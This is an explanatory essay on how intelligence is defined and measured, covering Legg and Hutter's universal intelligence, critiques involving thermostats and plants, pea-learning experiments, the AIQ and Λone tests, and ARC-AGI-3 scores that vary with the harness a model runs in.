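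This fits AIXI fairly well, because its behaviour depends on the machine it uses to weigh hypotheses. It fits Legg and Hutter's measure less well, because the measure scores policies, which are complete descriptions of behaviour and so already include the interpreter's effect. In the toy case, the exchange changed the tester's weights but not the behaviour of any policy. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also states that the choice of machine can make any software agent optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove exact optimality only for limited lifetimes. Their general result is that a computable policy can come as close as desired to the maximum.

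Bennett extends the criticism to Chollet's measure because it also uses Kolmogorov complexity. That measure should usually depend less on the reference machine than Legg and Hutter's does. Chollet's formula compares program lengths as fractions of a solution's length, so a few extra bits matter little if the solution is long. Legg and Hutter put the length in an exponent, so a few extra bits matter however long the program is. Small differences could still accumulate in Chollet's formula because it adds up information over many training steps.

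Bennett instead treats the agent as part of the environment. The environment has a set of possible states, and a fact is anything true in some of them. A vocabulary is a chosen list of facts, and a statement combines facts that can be true together. A policy is a statement that limits which outputs are acceptable. Its "weakness" is the number of statements that include it, so weaker policies leave more possibilities open. Bennett argues that a learner should choose the weakest policy that fits its examples, not the shortest. He proves that this gives the best chance of generalizing if all tasks in the vocabulary are equally likely.

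Bennett reports that, in experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing the weakest policy improved the rate of generalization by 110% to 500% compared with choosing the simplest. This is evidence that weakness is a useful guide for learning, but not that the resulting scale is objective, because both the measure of weakness and the assumption of equally likely tasks depend on the vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary has four facts: the lamp is on, the lamp is off, the heater is on and the heater is off. Three statements include "the lamp is on": that fact alone, that fact with the heater on, and that fact with the heater off. Three also include "the heater is on", so the two are equally weak. If we add two facts, that the heater is on low and that it is on high, nine statements include "the heater is on" but only seven include "the lamp is on". Adding two brightness settings for the lamp instead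 would reverse the order.

Bennett's upper bound on intelligence requires no choice between vocabularies because it allows every possible fact. He acknowledges that no real system could reach it, because we can build only systems with finite vocabularies. The bound also takes the list of states as given, and dividing one state into two would change the counts again.

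## Do the measures count thermostats and plants as intelligent?

Some critics would reject Legg and Hutter's definition as too broad even if everyone agreed on a reference machine. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then bacteria, plants and perhaps thermostats seem to have it.

Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, argue that adapting to an environment cannot define intelligence, because human skin adapts to sunlight by tanning, which takes no thought, and birds adapt to the seasons by migrating, which is partly instinct. Among AI definitions, they mainly criticise Wang's, though the tanning example is a little unfair to him because he restricts his definition to information-processing systems. They discuss Legg and Hutter's definition separately and find it similar to their own, but they criticise it for not requiring the goals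 to be new to the agent, not referring to the agent's maximal capacity, and not specifying the processes that produce the behaviour.

Chen groups Legg and Hutter with Wang and makes the same objection to both. Chen argues that the objection holds even if intelligence requires success at varied tasks in diverse environments, and not just adaptation. Some viruses infect several host species, tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, and small jumping spiders move differently depending on the prey they are hunting. In Chen's view, people usually credit these creatures with little or no intelligence.

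The spider is a poor example because it chooses a different approach for each kind of prey, an ability an intelligence test might look for. The virus and the tardigrade are better examples because they succeed in many places without seeming to choose anything.

### Three claims in one objection

The objection combines three claims: that the measure gives such systems some score, that this score is high, and that any score above zero makes a system intelligent.

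The first claim is true of every policy, because some computable environments give the full reward whatever the agent does. Even an agent that repeats one action forever therefore scores above zero. This is not worrying, because a measure can apply to things that have very little of what it measures.

Legg and Hutter do not make the third claim. Universal intelligence is a scale without a threshold. The obvious threshold to add is the score of an agent that acts at random. In Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's balanced environments, a random agent's expected score is 0, so the threshold would be 0.

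Only the second claim could undermine the measure. If a thermostat scored higher than systems that are plainly more intelligent, the measure would rank them in the wrong order.

### A thermostat in balanced games

The set of games in the earlier toy case includes one that always rewards "up" and none that always rewards "down". The policy that always chooses "up" beats both the random policy and the chess specialist on this set, but that result may support the critics less than it seems to.

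Suppose we add a "down" game that also takes 2 bits to describe and so has a weight of 1/4. The "up" policy gets no reward in it. The random policy gets half the reward, which adds 0.125 to its score, and the learner gets 0.9, which adds 0.225. The alternation game is also one-sided, so we can add a 3-bit repetition game that rewards the agent whenever it repeats its previous choice.

| Policy | Original three games | With "down" game | With "down" and repetition games |
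|---|---|---|---|
| Always "up" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Random | 0.1875 | 0.3125 | 0.375 |
| Learner | 0.3375 | 0.5625 | 0.675 |
| Chess specialist | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

The "up" policy scores lower than the random one with the "down" game, and the same with both new games. It originally beat the random policy only because the games happened to suit it.

The chess specialist stays last in every column, and the "up" policy scores at least eight times as much. Balance cannot change this, because it results from the heavy weight on simple games. A critic who finds it absurd to rank a constant policy above Deep Blue has a valid objection to how little chess counts.

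A thermostat is slightly more complicated than the "up" policy because it responds to a reading. A device with two readings, cold and warm, and two settings, on and off, can follow four fixed rules. Suppose each rule is rewarded in one of four equally weighted games, and cold and warm readings are equally common whatever the device does. An ordinary thermostat, which turns on when cold and off when warm, would score 1 in the game that rewards its rule and 0 in the game that rewards the opposite. It would score 0.5 in the games that reward always being on or always being off, because it would be right half the time. Its average would be 0.5, the same as random switching and lower than that of a learner that scored 0.9 in every game.

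More sensors would not raise a fixed rule's average score. A device with five two-state sensors can tell 32 situations apart and could follow any of about 4.3 billion fixed rules. If each rule had its own game and all the games counted equally, every fixed rule would still average 0.5. A learner could do better because situations recur, and it could use what it found out the first time.

The same result follows from Alexander and Hutter's theorem that any agent that ignores its rewards scores 0 on a symmetric reference machine. A thermostat ignores its rewards, since it would keep heating a cold room even if the owner preferred the room cold.

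However, Legg and Hutter do not require the reference machine to be symmetric. An asymmetric machine could give most of the weight to an environment that rewards "on when cold", and the thermostat would then score very well. The critics are therefore right that the definition alone does not rule out a high score for a thermostat. A defender of the measure has good reason to ask for balanced weights, which do rule it out.

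### Money, muscle and policy

A tardigrade survives in extreme places because of its body. Whether this survival counts toward its intelligence depends on whether we use the English or the mathematical version of Legg and Hutter's definition.

A forum post, *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, argues that a billion dollars would greatly improve a person's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments without making that person more intelligent. It says much the same about physical strength, attractiveness, charisma and powerful friends.

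A commenter replied that the formula already leaves out money, because wealth is a fact about the world and an agent brings only its way of responding to a new environment. The commenter added that it makes no sense to call an algorithm physically strong in the formal framework. The post's writer answered that strength and charisma seem to belong to a person as much as intelligence does, since all three depend on the body. The writer also argued that a billion dollars would have helped almost anyone between 1900 and 2020, a fairly wide range of environments. Knowing the birth and death dates of American presidents is useful much less often, yet people usually count factual knowledge as part of intelligence.

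The commenter is right about the formula. The post is also right about the English sentence, which appears without the mathematical framework's assumptions in the collection of definitions by Legg and Hutter that the post discusses. By the end of the exchange, the commenter admitted that the boundary becomes less clear when the agent is part of the physical world, and the post's writer accepted that the definition works under the framework's assumptions.

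The same distinction applies to living things. A cactus survives drought partly because its stem stores water. To apply the formula to a cactus, we would have to treat the stem as part of the environment, where it would help any policy connected to it. The policy gets credit only for responses that depend on what has happened to the plant, such as growing towards light or growing more roots where the soil is wet. Skin tanning in sunlight also counts as part of a policy, though it is a fixed response and no better than a thermostat's.

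The formula therefore avoids most of Chen's examples, because a tough body does not raise an agent's score. Chen also criticizes definitions based on adaptation for rewarding reactions to the present and undervaluing planning. The formula avoids this criticism too, because planning ahead raises an agent's universal intelligence, as Legg and Hutter's playground slide example showed.

The post proposes that intelligence helps an agent both choose plans that suit its values and carry them out, whereas money and strength mainly help with carrying them out. This distinction works well for people but is hard to apply to a tardigrade, which may not have any plans.

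### Connecting a plant to the test

Before we can score a plant, we have to decide which of the things that happen to it are observations, which are rewards, and which of its responses are actions. These decisions make up the interface, which must exist before Legg and Hutter's formula can be applied.

In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that a test for every kind of subject, including plants, needs one fixed task and a different interface for each subject. A bad interface can hide intelligence, as it did for Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. People thought she was in a vegetative state until they noticed that she could spell words by blinking.

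An interface can also make a subject look more intelligent than it is. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose that a fair interface must neither add information about the task nor hide any. Suppose a pea seedling plays the "up" game. It grows in a tube that forks, growth into the left arm counts as "up", and light is the reward. If the light shines in the left arm from the start, the seedling will grow towards it and win, because the position of the reward reveals the answer. If the light comes on only after the seedling has entered an arm, growing towards light doesn't help, and the seedling can do better than chance only by learning from earlier rounds.

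With enough computing power in the interface, the seedling could even play chess as well as a chess engine. The engine would work out the best move and shine a light on the side that represents it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention one mathematical requirement, that the interface translate signals one-to-one so that no information is lost. This would not exclude the chess engine, since a signal that contains both the position and the best move still identifies the position. They acknowledge that the translation may take computation and that the interface therefore needs further constraints.

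The choice of interface also affects the chess specialist's low score. It earned nothing in the "up", "down" and alternation games because chess moves had no meaning there in the toy case. Suppose the program stayed the same, but the interface mapped half of its possible moves to "up" and the other half to "down", and its choices fell evenly and without pattern between them. It would then earn half the reward in each of the three games, and its score would rise from 0.031 to 0.344, ahead of the random policy at 0.3125 and the "up" policy at 0.25.

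Time is also a problem for plants. In the pea experiments described below, each seedling made one choice after three days of training. If a learner needed ten such rounds to discover a pattern, the test would take more than a month, and the plant could not undo its earlier growth between rounds. A plant might then score low only because it is slow.

### Can peas learn?

If the weights are balanced, a plant that follows a fixed rule scores no better than chance, however well the rule suits its habitat. A plant that learns could score better. The best-known evidence that plants can learn by association is *Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016).

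The pea experiment followed Ivan Pavlov's work with dogs, in which a sound that regularly came before food eventually made the dogs salivate on its own. The peas got blue light instead of food and the breeze from a small fan instead of the sound. Each of 45 seedlings grew in the dark inside a Y-shaped pipe. Over three days of training, the fan came on before the light in each session. One group had the fan and light in the same arm of the pipe, and the other had them in opposite arms. The light changed sides between sessions so that the seedlings could not just get used to one side.

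On the fourth day, when the seedlings were about to reach the fork, the light stayed off. A control group of 19 received no signal, and all of them grew into the arm where the light had last appeared. The other 26 received only the fan, placed so that seedlings following their training would grow into the opposite arm. Of those trained with the fan and light together, 62% grew towards the fan, and of those trained with the two apart, 69% grew away from it.

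The difference from the control group is striking, but the fan might have disrupted the seedlings' growth towards the last light and made them enter either arm at random. With 13 seedlings in each fan group, the percentages amount to 8 and 9 seedlings, so 17 out of 26 followed the cue. Chance alone would produce at least that many about 8% of the time.

A second experiment, with 83 seedlings, gave some support to the learning explanation. Most of the tested seedlings trained during the daytime phase of their temperature cycle again grew towards the fan, compared with only 47% and 20% in the other two groups. Gagliano and colleagues concluded that peas learn during the part of the day when searching for light is useful.

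In *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (2020), the plant biologist Kasey Markel repeated the first experiment with more plants and a scorer who did not know which treatment each plant had received. Markel found no sign of learning. The table gives the number of plants in each comparison and the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the fan had no effect.

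| Training | Gagliano and colleagues: fan and control | p | Markel: fan and control | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and light in same arm | 13 and 10 | 0.0027 | 61 and 60 | 0.335 |
| Fan and light in opposite arms | 13 and 9 | 0.0017 | 42 and 40 | 0.387 |

Unlike the original controls, Markel's control plants had only a slight tendency to grow towards where light had last appeared, which made any learned response harder to detect. Markel also used a different variety of pea, because the original was unavailable, and excluded about 40% of the plants for growing too fast or too slowly.

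Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, argued that the replication could not have worked. An experiment of this kind needs a signal that reliably produces a response before any training, as food does in dogs. Light did not do this for Markel's plants. They suggested that light had leaked between mazes too close together in a small chamber.

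Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, agreed that the weak response to light had made learning harder to detect. But Markel found the response in the original study more surprising than its absence in the replication. Most experiments on growth towards light use at least three hours of light from one side. These seedlings got one hour, mostly from above, after earlier sessions with light from the opposite side. Markel compared photographs of the two set-ups and concluded that the cameras caused most of the apparent difference in brightness, though the closer spacing did let in more background light. Markel added that the failed replication did not rule out learning in plants.

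Neither study settles whether plants can learn. Learning would have been hard to detect in Markel's plants, and the original result rests on a few dozen seedlings and a response to light that an independent attempt could not reproduce. Older studies, mostly from the 1960s, had mixed results, and nobody had replicated the positive ones, according to a review cited in *Debunking a myth*.

More recent evidence concerns gene activity rather than the behaviour of whole plants. In *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*, Farkas, Király and colleagues (2025) exposed tomato plants to ultrasound and simulated drought together, then gave them only one of the two five or ten days later. They report that one stimulus had become a predictor of the other for three of the four genes they examined. They sampled three plants per treatment each time, and which stimulus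 they treated as the predictor depended on the gene. *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes* takes a more favourable view of the field, holding that evidence for association in plants has been growing.

Even a clear success in the pea experiment would not show learning from the consequences of one's own actions, the kind that matters most for Legg and Hutter's score. *Debunking a myth* distinguishes this from Pavlovian learning, giving the example of a rat that presses a lever by accident, gets food and learns to press it again. In the pea experiment, the light came on at set times whatever the seedlings did. A pea that learned to follow the fan could do well in environments where one signal predicts another, but it might never discover that its own actions had led to a reward.

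### The case for plant intelligence

People who call plants intelligent have other arguments besides Pavlovian learning. The philosopher Paco Calvo, quoted by Worldcrunch, argues that an automatic reaction is always the same, whereas a plant's response depends on light, temperature, chemicals, gravity and threats at the same time. He adds that no one is in charge inside a plant, but says "there's no one running our brains either".

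*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* (Rosciglione, 2026) reviews the biology behind such claims. When an insect damages a leaf, electrical signals can spread through the plant and start defences in parts the insect has not touched. Plants also release chemicals that prompt neighbouring plants to prepare for attack. Genetically similar plants can grow into very different forms in different places, which makes sense for organisms that cannot move away from bad conditions.

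Rosciglione concludes that plants are not intelligent in the strong sense of solving problems consciously or deliberately, but may have a minimal, non-conscious kind of cognition. Such cognition requires an organism to combine several signals according to context, choose flexibly between responses, use information from beyond the immediate stimulus, and adjust as a whole in ways that go beyond simple stimulus and response. A thermostat fails at least three of these conditions because it has one signal, one rule and no memory.

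Florka (2025), in *Do Plants Have Cognition?*, instead allows plants a form of intelligence, based on their flexible growth and metabolism, but denies that they have cognition. The two writers agree on much of the biology and differ mainly over which words to use. Chis Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, describe a wider research programme to look for simple forms of cognition across living things, including organisms without brains.

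The strongest point in this defence is that a plant acts by growing. Critics who dismiss growth as something that happens to the body may be judging plants by how animals act. Legg and Hutter's framework accepts any output as an action, so growth can count. It can also account for memory. *Mimosa pudica*, a plant that folds its leaves when touched, gradually folds them less if the touching continues, so its response depends on its history as well as the latest touch.

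But sensitivity to context alone does not raise a plant's score much. A rule that combines five signals is still a fixed rule, and it averages no better than chance in balanced games. Evolution has fitted a plant's rules to conditions on Earth, and a measure like Goertzel's, which gives more weight to likely environments, would score the plant higher for that. Legg and Hutter's measure spreads its weight over every computable environment, most of which don't involve soil or sunlight. A plant could therefore do very well on one measure and badly on the other, and both results could be correct.

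### Narrowing the definition

Chen considers counting only adaptations that come from an individual's beliefs and desires, which would exclude bacteria and similar cases. This would bring the definition closer to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Chen rejects the restriction because it would make the definition less exact and harder to test, since we would first have to find out what a system believes and wants.

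The condition might not even exclude thermostats, since they do have beliefs on McCarthy's account. A stricter account of belief would exclude them, but the explanation for why they fail would then come from that account rather than from the measure.

Gignac and Szodorai restrict intelligence differently. They define human intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve new goals through perception and cognition, and artificial intelligence as the same capacity exercised through computational algorithms. Requiring new goals excludes the thermostat, which cannot switch to keeping a room cold by turning a heater off. The requirement also fits the balanced games, where only an agent that can adjust to an unfamiliar game beats chance. But the two definitions cover only people and artificial systems, so they leave open whether plants are intelligent.

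Chen describes another approach, a 2025 proposal by Gamez that measures intelligence relative to an "umwelt", the environment as it exists for a particular subject. A history teacher who reasons brilliantly about the past but poorly about physics would get a separate score for each. Plants and chess programs would be scored only on tasks within their own umwelts.

This is a fairer way to describe what a system can do, but it makes comparison harder. A thermostat might get a perfect score of 1 in its tiny world of "cold" and "warm", while a person gets 0.7 in each of a thousand more demanding ones. Gamez proposes adding the scores for all the umwelts, which gives 1 for the thermostat and 700 for the person. Chen objects that nobody can list every umwelt, so the total depends on which ones the tester includes. It also depends on how the tester divides them. If someone split the thermostat's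 world into one for each room in a building, its total would rise even though its abilities hadn't changed.

### Intelligence density

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, accepts that every physical system has some degree of intelligence and tries to make the simple ones score appropriately. Choi compares the number of different things a system can do with the amount of information needed to describe it. The resulting "intelligence density" of a system $S$ is:

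$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{\log_2 N(S)}{C(S)}$$

Here $C(S)$ is the length of the system's full description in bits, and $N(S)$ is the number of independent outputs it can give to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not shorten the description of the other. A river responds to thousands of different slopes, but its response to one slope is almost entirely predictable from its response to another, so these responses count as roughly one output.

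| System | Independent outputs | Description | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | At most 1 | Any length | 0 |
| River | About 1 | Any length | About 0 |
| Table of single-digit multiplication | 100 | 700 bits | 0.01 |
| Table of replies to every 100-word conversation | $10^{400}$ | $10^{403}$ bits | About $10^{-400}$ |
| Logic gate | 2 | 4 bits | 0.25 |
| Circuit that adds $n$-bit numbers | Number grows exponentially with $n$ | Length grows with $n$ | Roughly constant |
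| Program that multiplies numbers of any length | No limit | Fixed length | No limit |

The figures are approximate, and some of them count questions, although the definition requires counting distinct answers. Counting distinct answers would change some of the densities but not the pattern. For example, the 100 single-digit multiplications have only 37 distinct products, which lowers that table's density to about 0.007.

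Choi cares more about how density changes as the range of problems grows than about its individual values. A table needs more entries as the range grows, so its density falls towards zero. The multiplication program's description stays the same however long the numbers are, so its density grows without limit. Choi says this program "knows" multiplication, whereas the table has memorised it and the adding circuit computes without knowing.

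This measure handles Block's look-up table better than Legg and Hutter's does, because the table's long description gives it a density of almost zero. But like Chollet's measure, it requires someone to look inside the system.

However, a simple device can have a high density. A thermostat has two outputs, so if its description is as short as a logic gate's, its density is also 0.25. A program with a million-bit description and $2^{1000}$ independent outputs has a density of only 0.001. Choi could answer that the thermostat has a fixed range of problems and so cannot know anything, whatever its density.

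That answer excludes the thermostat but includes other trivial systems, such as a program that repeats whatever someone types. The program's description is short and fixed, and the number of different strings it can print grows without limit as the inputs get longer. Most long strings are independent of one another because most have no pattern. By Choi's definition, the program knows how to copy, and its density has no upper limit, like that of the multiplication program.

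Choi also makes the density depend on how we describe a system. A brain has one density if we describe its synapses and count the sentences it produces, and another if we describe its molecules and count the ways its proteins fold. A plant would also have many densities, because a pea seedling has two outputs if we count only whether it turns left or right, and an enormous number if we count every shape its roots could take.

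## What happens when the measures are run as tests

Legg and Hutter's formula is incomputable, so scoring a real agent requires an approximation. Testers usually choose a reference machine, generate random programs to serve as environments, stop any that run too long, and average the agent's rewards. The definition leaves most of these choices open, and some of them change how agents rank.

### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

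Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, followed this recipe closely and called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Their way of sampling avoids calculating Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a tester writes a program by flipping a coin for each bit until the program is complete. Any particular 10-bit program then comes up with probability $2^{-10}$, and any particular 11-bit program half as often. Short programs already turn up more often, so the tester can take a plain average:

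$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of programs in the sample, and $\hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$ is the reward that agent $\pi$ collected in one trial with program $p_i$.

The weights differ slightly from Legg and Hutter's because every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, not just the shortest. This saves the tester a great deal of computation. Legg and Veness note that Hernández-Orallo's letter puzzles from the 1990s required running more than 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program. The drawback is that an AIQ tester never learns how complex any particular environment is.

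Legg and Veness chose BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as the reference machine. Each symbol stands for a simple operation, such as moving along a tape or adding 1 to the number in a cell, and valid programs are easy to generate at random. Legg and Veness added a ninth symbol, `%`, which writes a random value. In each cycle, the program can read the agent's actions, and it then writes a reward and an observation. The test rescales the reward to between −100 and 100.

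Even a tiny program can serve as a test problem. In `,.` the comma reads the agent's action and the full stop writes it out as the reward, so higher-numbered actions earn more reward. In `,%.` the `%` replaces the action with a random value before the full stop writes it out, so the agent's actions don't affect the reward.

No general method can tell whether a program will stop. Legg and Veness therefore allow 1,000 steps of computation per cycle and discard any program that goes over, keeping about 90%. They also cannot tell whether a random program stays within Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward, so they drop the cap and use fixed-length trials in which every cycle counts equally.

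The first bit of each program determines whether the machine reverses the sign of the rewards, and the test runs every program with and without the reversal. An agent that acts at random therefore has an expected score of 0, as does a thermostat or any other fixed rule that ignores its rewards. The same is true on Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machines.

Legg and Veness compared six agents. Random chooses its actions at random. Freq ignores observations, tracks the average reward for each action and usually repeats the action with the highest average. Three others use Q-learning, a standard method from 1989 that estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. Q(0) is the basic version, Q(λ) is a more general one, and HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate. The last agent, MC-AIXI, approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible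 futures.

In trials of 100,000 cycles, the scores came out in that order, with Random at 0 and MC-AIXI at the top. Each agent was tested on 10,000 sampled programs, except MC-AIXI, which is much slower to run. In shorter trials every learner scored lower, and MC-AIXI was no longer at the top because it learns slowly. The ranking therefore depends on the length of the trials, which is the kind of setting Legg and Hutter had tried to keep out of their definition.

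Legg and Veness also varied the machine by changing the number of tape symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, swapping the order of reward and observation, and allowing more computing time. They reported no important change in the results. They were somewhat encouraged that BF was the first and only reference machine they had tried, but acknowledged that it was a single data point.

### Reproducing the scores

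Ondřej Vadinský, of the University of Economics in Prague, repeated the experiments with new samples of programs. The table, from *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016), gives the new score minus the original, with confidence intervals.

| Agent | 1,000 cycles | 10,000 cycles | 100,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
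| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The four simpler agents scored almost the same as before, and the order of the agents' best scores did not change. MC-AIXI's scores changed more, probably because Vadinský did not know which settings Legg and Veness had used for it.

Vadinský tried 840 combinations of settings for MC-AIXI. In the longest trials, the combinations averaged 47.5, but the averages for groups of similar settings ranged from 27 to 52. The biggest factor was how far ahead the agent planned. Versions that looked only one cycle ahead averaged 39.8, compared with 49.5 for those that looked two to five cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter's playground slide example would lead us to expect such a gap. Because the settings can matter more than the choice between MC-AIXI and another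 method, it is hard to give MC-AIXI a single AIQ.

One result contradicted the original: the agents' ranking changed when Vadinský varied the number of symbols, and with it the number of actions. Larger action spaces lowered every agent's score except Freq's, and MC-AIXI's fell the most. The agents' settings may have been too finely tuned to five symbols. Still, an ordinary change to one setting reversed the ranking, without the kind of perverse reference machine that Hibbard, and Leike and Hutter, constructed in their proofs.

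Vadinský also questioned the environments. Some of the programs base the reward purely on chance, some provide no observation, and some overwrite the agent's action with a random value, as `,%.` does. Such programs make the scores hard to interpret because the highest possible AIQ is unknown. If the agent's actions had no effect in a fifth of the environments, for example, the maximum would be 80.

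Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, considered the test reliable overall but noted that the differences between agents were small, perhaps because the environments were not complex enough. That seems likely, since almost 40% of the programs that Legg and Veness generated had ten symbols or fewer, and in an environment like `,.` an agent that only counts rewards will do about as well as one that plans. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, tried two methods that train neural networks. With enough training, their best scores were comparable to those of Q-learning, but there were large differences when training was short.

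AIQ can sample a wider range of environments than any other test discussed here, because any program in a universal language can come up. But much of the sample consists of trivial programs, and Legg and Veness found many programs of around 30 symbols incomprehensible. A high AIQ is good evidence that an agent can learn from reward in small abstract environments. It does not show whether the agent could learn to cook or play chess, since a random sample of short programs is very unlikely to include anything similar.

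### Twenty people and a simple learner

AIQ compared programs with one another, but in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave people and a program the same test. The test, called Λone (Lambda-one), was a prototype of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test without the timing or the adaptive difficulty.

The player moves between cells, which people see as coloured squares. Two other characters, Good and Evil, each repeat a fixed sequence of moves. The player receives a positive reward in Good's cell and a negative one in Evil's. Neutral symbols represent the characters, so the player has to find out which is which.

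The test has seven exercises, which range in size from three to nine cells. The smallest allows 20 moves and the largest 80. On average, Good's sequence has as many steps as the exercise has cells, so it repeats about seven to nine times before the exercise ends. A player who spots the pattern in time can follow Good or wait for it.

Twenty people from a university department, aged between 20 and 50, took the test, and a Q-learning program was run in the same environments. The researchers had picked the program's settings by trying 400 combinations for 1,000 sessions each. On a scale where random play has an expected score of 0 and the maximum is 1, the program averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant.

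With a sample of only 20, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage on either side. But it would probably have detected a moderate lead for people, and people were slightly behind.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues found this troubling because they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent. The program fills in a table of situations and actions, and it cannot apply what it learns from one kind of problem to another. They concluded that the scores did not reflect the difference in intelligence between people and the program. They compared the result with an earlier one, in which a fairly simple program had scored well on IQ tests. A test that ranks both people and machines sensibly among themselves might still fail to put them on one scale.

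Part of their explanation is that the program had settings chosen for these kinds of environment. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues add in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* that the environments contained no noise and were simple enough for a table to cover much of what could happen. Good and Evil never reacted to the player. Each exercise was also independent, so people could not use what they had learned in one to solve the next, which they should do much better than Q-learning.

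The more general explanation is that the problem lies in how the test weights environments. If simple environments are the most likely, most of the test consists of simple patterns, and even the complex environments offer little rich interaction. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wanted new weights that favour environments where knowledge builds up and where other agents respond.

Legg and Veness offered a different explanation. They pointed out that Λone used small networks of randomly connected cells instead of programs sampled from a universal machine, and they suspected that simple random patterns of this kind suit algorithms better than they suit people. On this view, the result counts against Λone but not against universal intelligence.

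Both explanations assume that people should have won. A defender of Legg and Hutter's measure could instead accept the result without contradiction, since Legg and Hutter had wondered whether some learning algorithms might compare well with humans across all computable environments. But Λone is too narrow to support that position. The test did show a similar pattern of difficulty for both kinds of player. Scores tended to be lower when a standard compression program could shorten the characters' sequence of moves less, with a correlation of −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people.

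### Games as a sample

Another option is to replace random programs with environments that people already find worthwhile. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposed sampling environments from a language for describing games. It added each environment's running time to its complexity, much as Levin's measure does, and limited the agent's time.

They also tried to separate learning from performance. The agent first practises without its rewards counting. It decides when to stop and cannot resume practice afterwards. If rewards during practice counted, an agent that explored boldly would lose points for its early mistakes, and one that avoided risks might look better than it was. Measuring improvement directly would be worse, because an agent could cheat by playing badly at first.

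By contrast, ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, counts every action from the first attempt. It is the third in a series of benchmarks based on Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficient learning. Each game is played on a 64 by 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Later levels combine the same rules in harder ways. There are 25 public games with 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026), plus 55 semi-private games that the organisers use for evaluations and 55 private ones for a competition.

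The scoring compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline from people playing for the first time. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) squares this ratio and limits the result to 115%. If $h$ is the baseline and $a$ the agent's number of actions, the score for a completed level is:

$$\min\left\{1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right\}$$

If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. Levels the agent doesn't complete score 0%, and later levels count more toward a game's total. The final score is the average over all games.

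The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* gives the best score at launch as 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. The original version gave 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. An agent would score about 0.5% if it finished every level but took 14 times as many actions as people, so a low total score could mean either that an agent fails levels or that it completes them slowly.

Progress was fast. ARC Prize scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

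### One model, two scores

A language model needs other software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness shows the model each new screen, carries out the action it chooses, and determines how much of its earlier work it can still see. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists results for two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

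OpenAI had raised the issue in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With two settings enabled, one to retain its reasoning and one to condense its conversations, Sol completed all six levels.

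The higher scores do not seem to come from spending more on computation. ARC Prize puts the cost of Astra's runs at $26,000 with the Standard harness and $19,000 with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting were solved with both harnesses. On those, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) and were about 3.7 times faster. The adapter lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, so the model does not have to repeat it.

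In Legg and Hutter's framework, anything that changes how a system uses its history changes its policy, so Astra with the Standard harness and Astra with the adapter are two agents that share a model. Their two scores don't contradict each other, just as two scores for MC-AIXI with different settings wouldn't. There is no score for the model alone, because the Standard score also depends on a harness.

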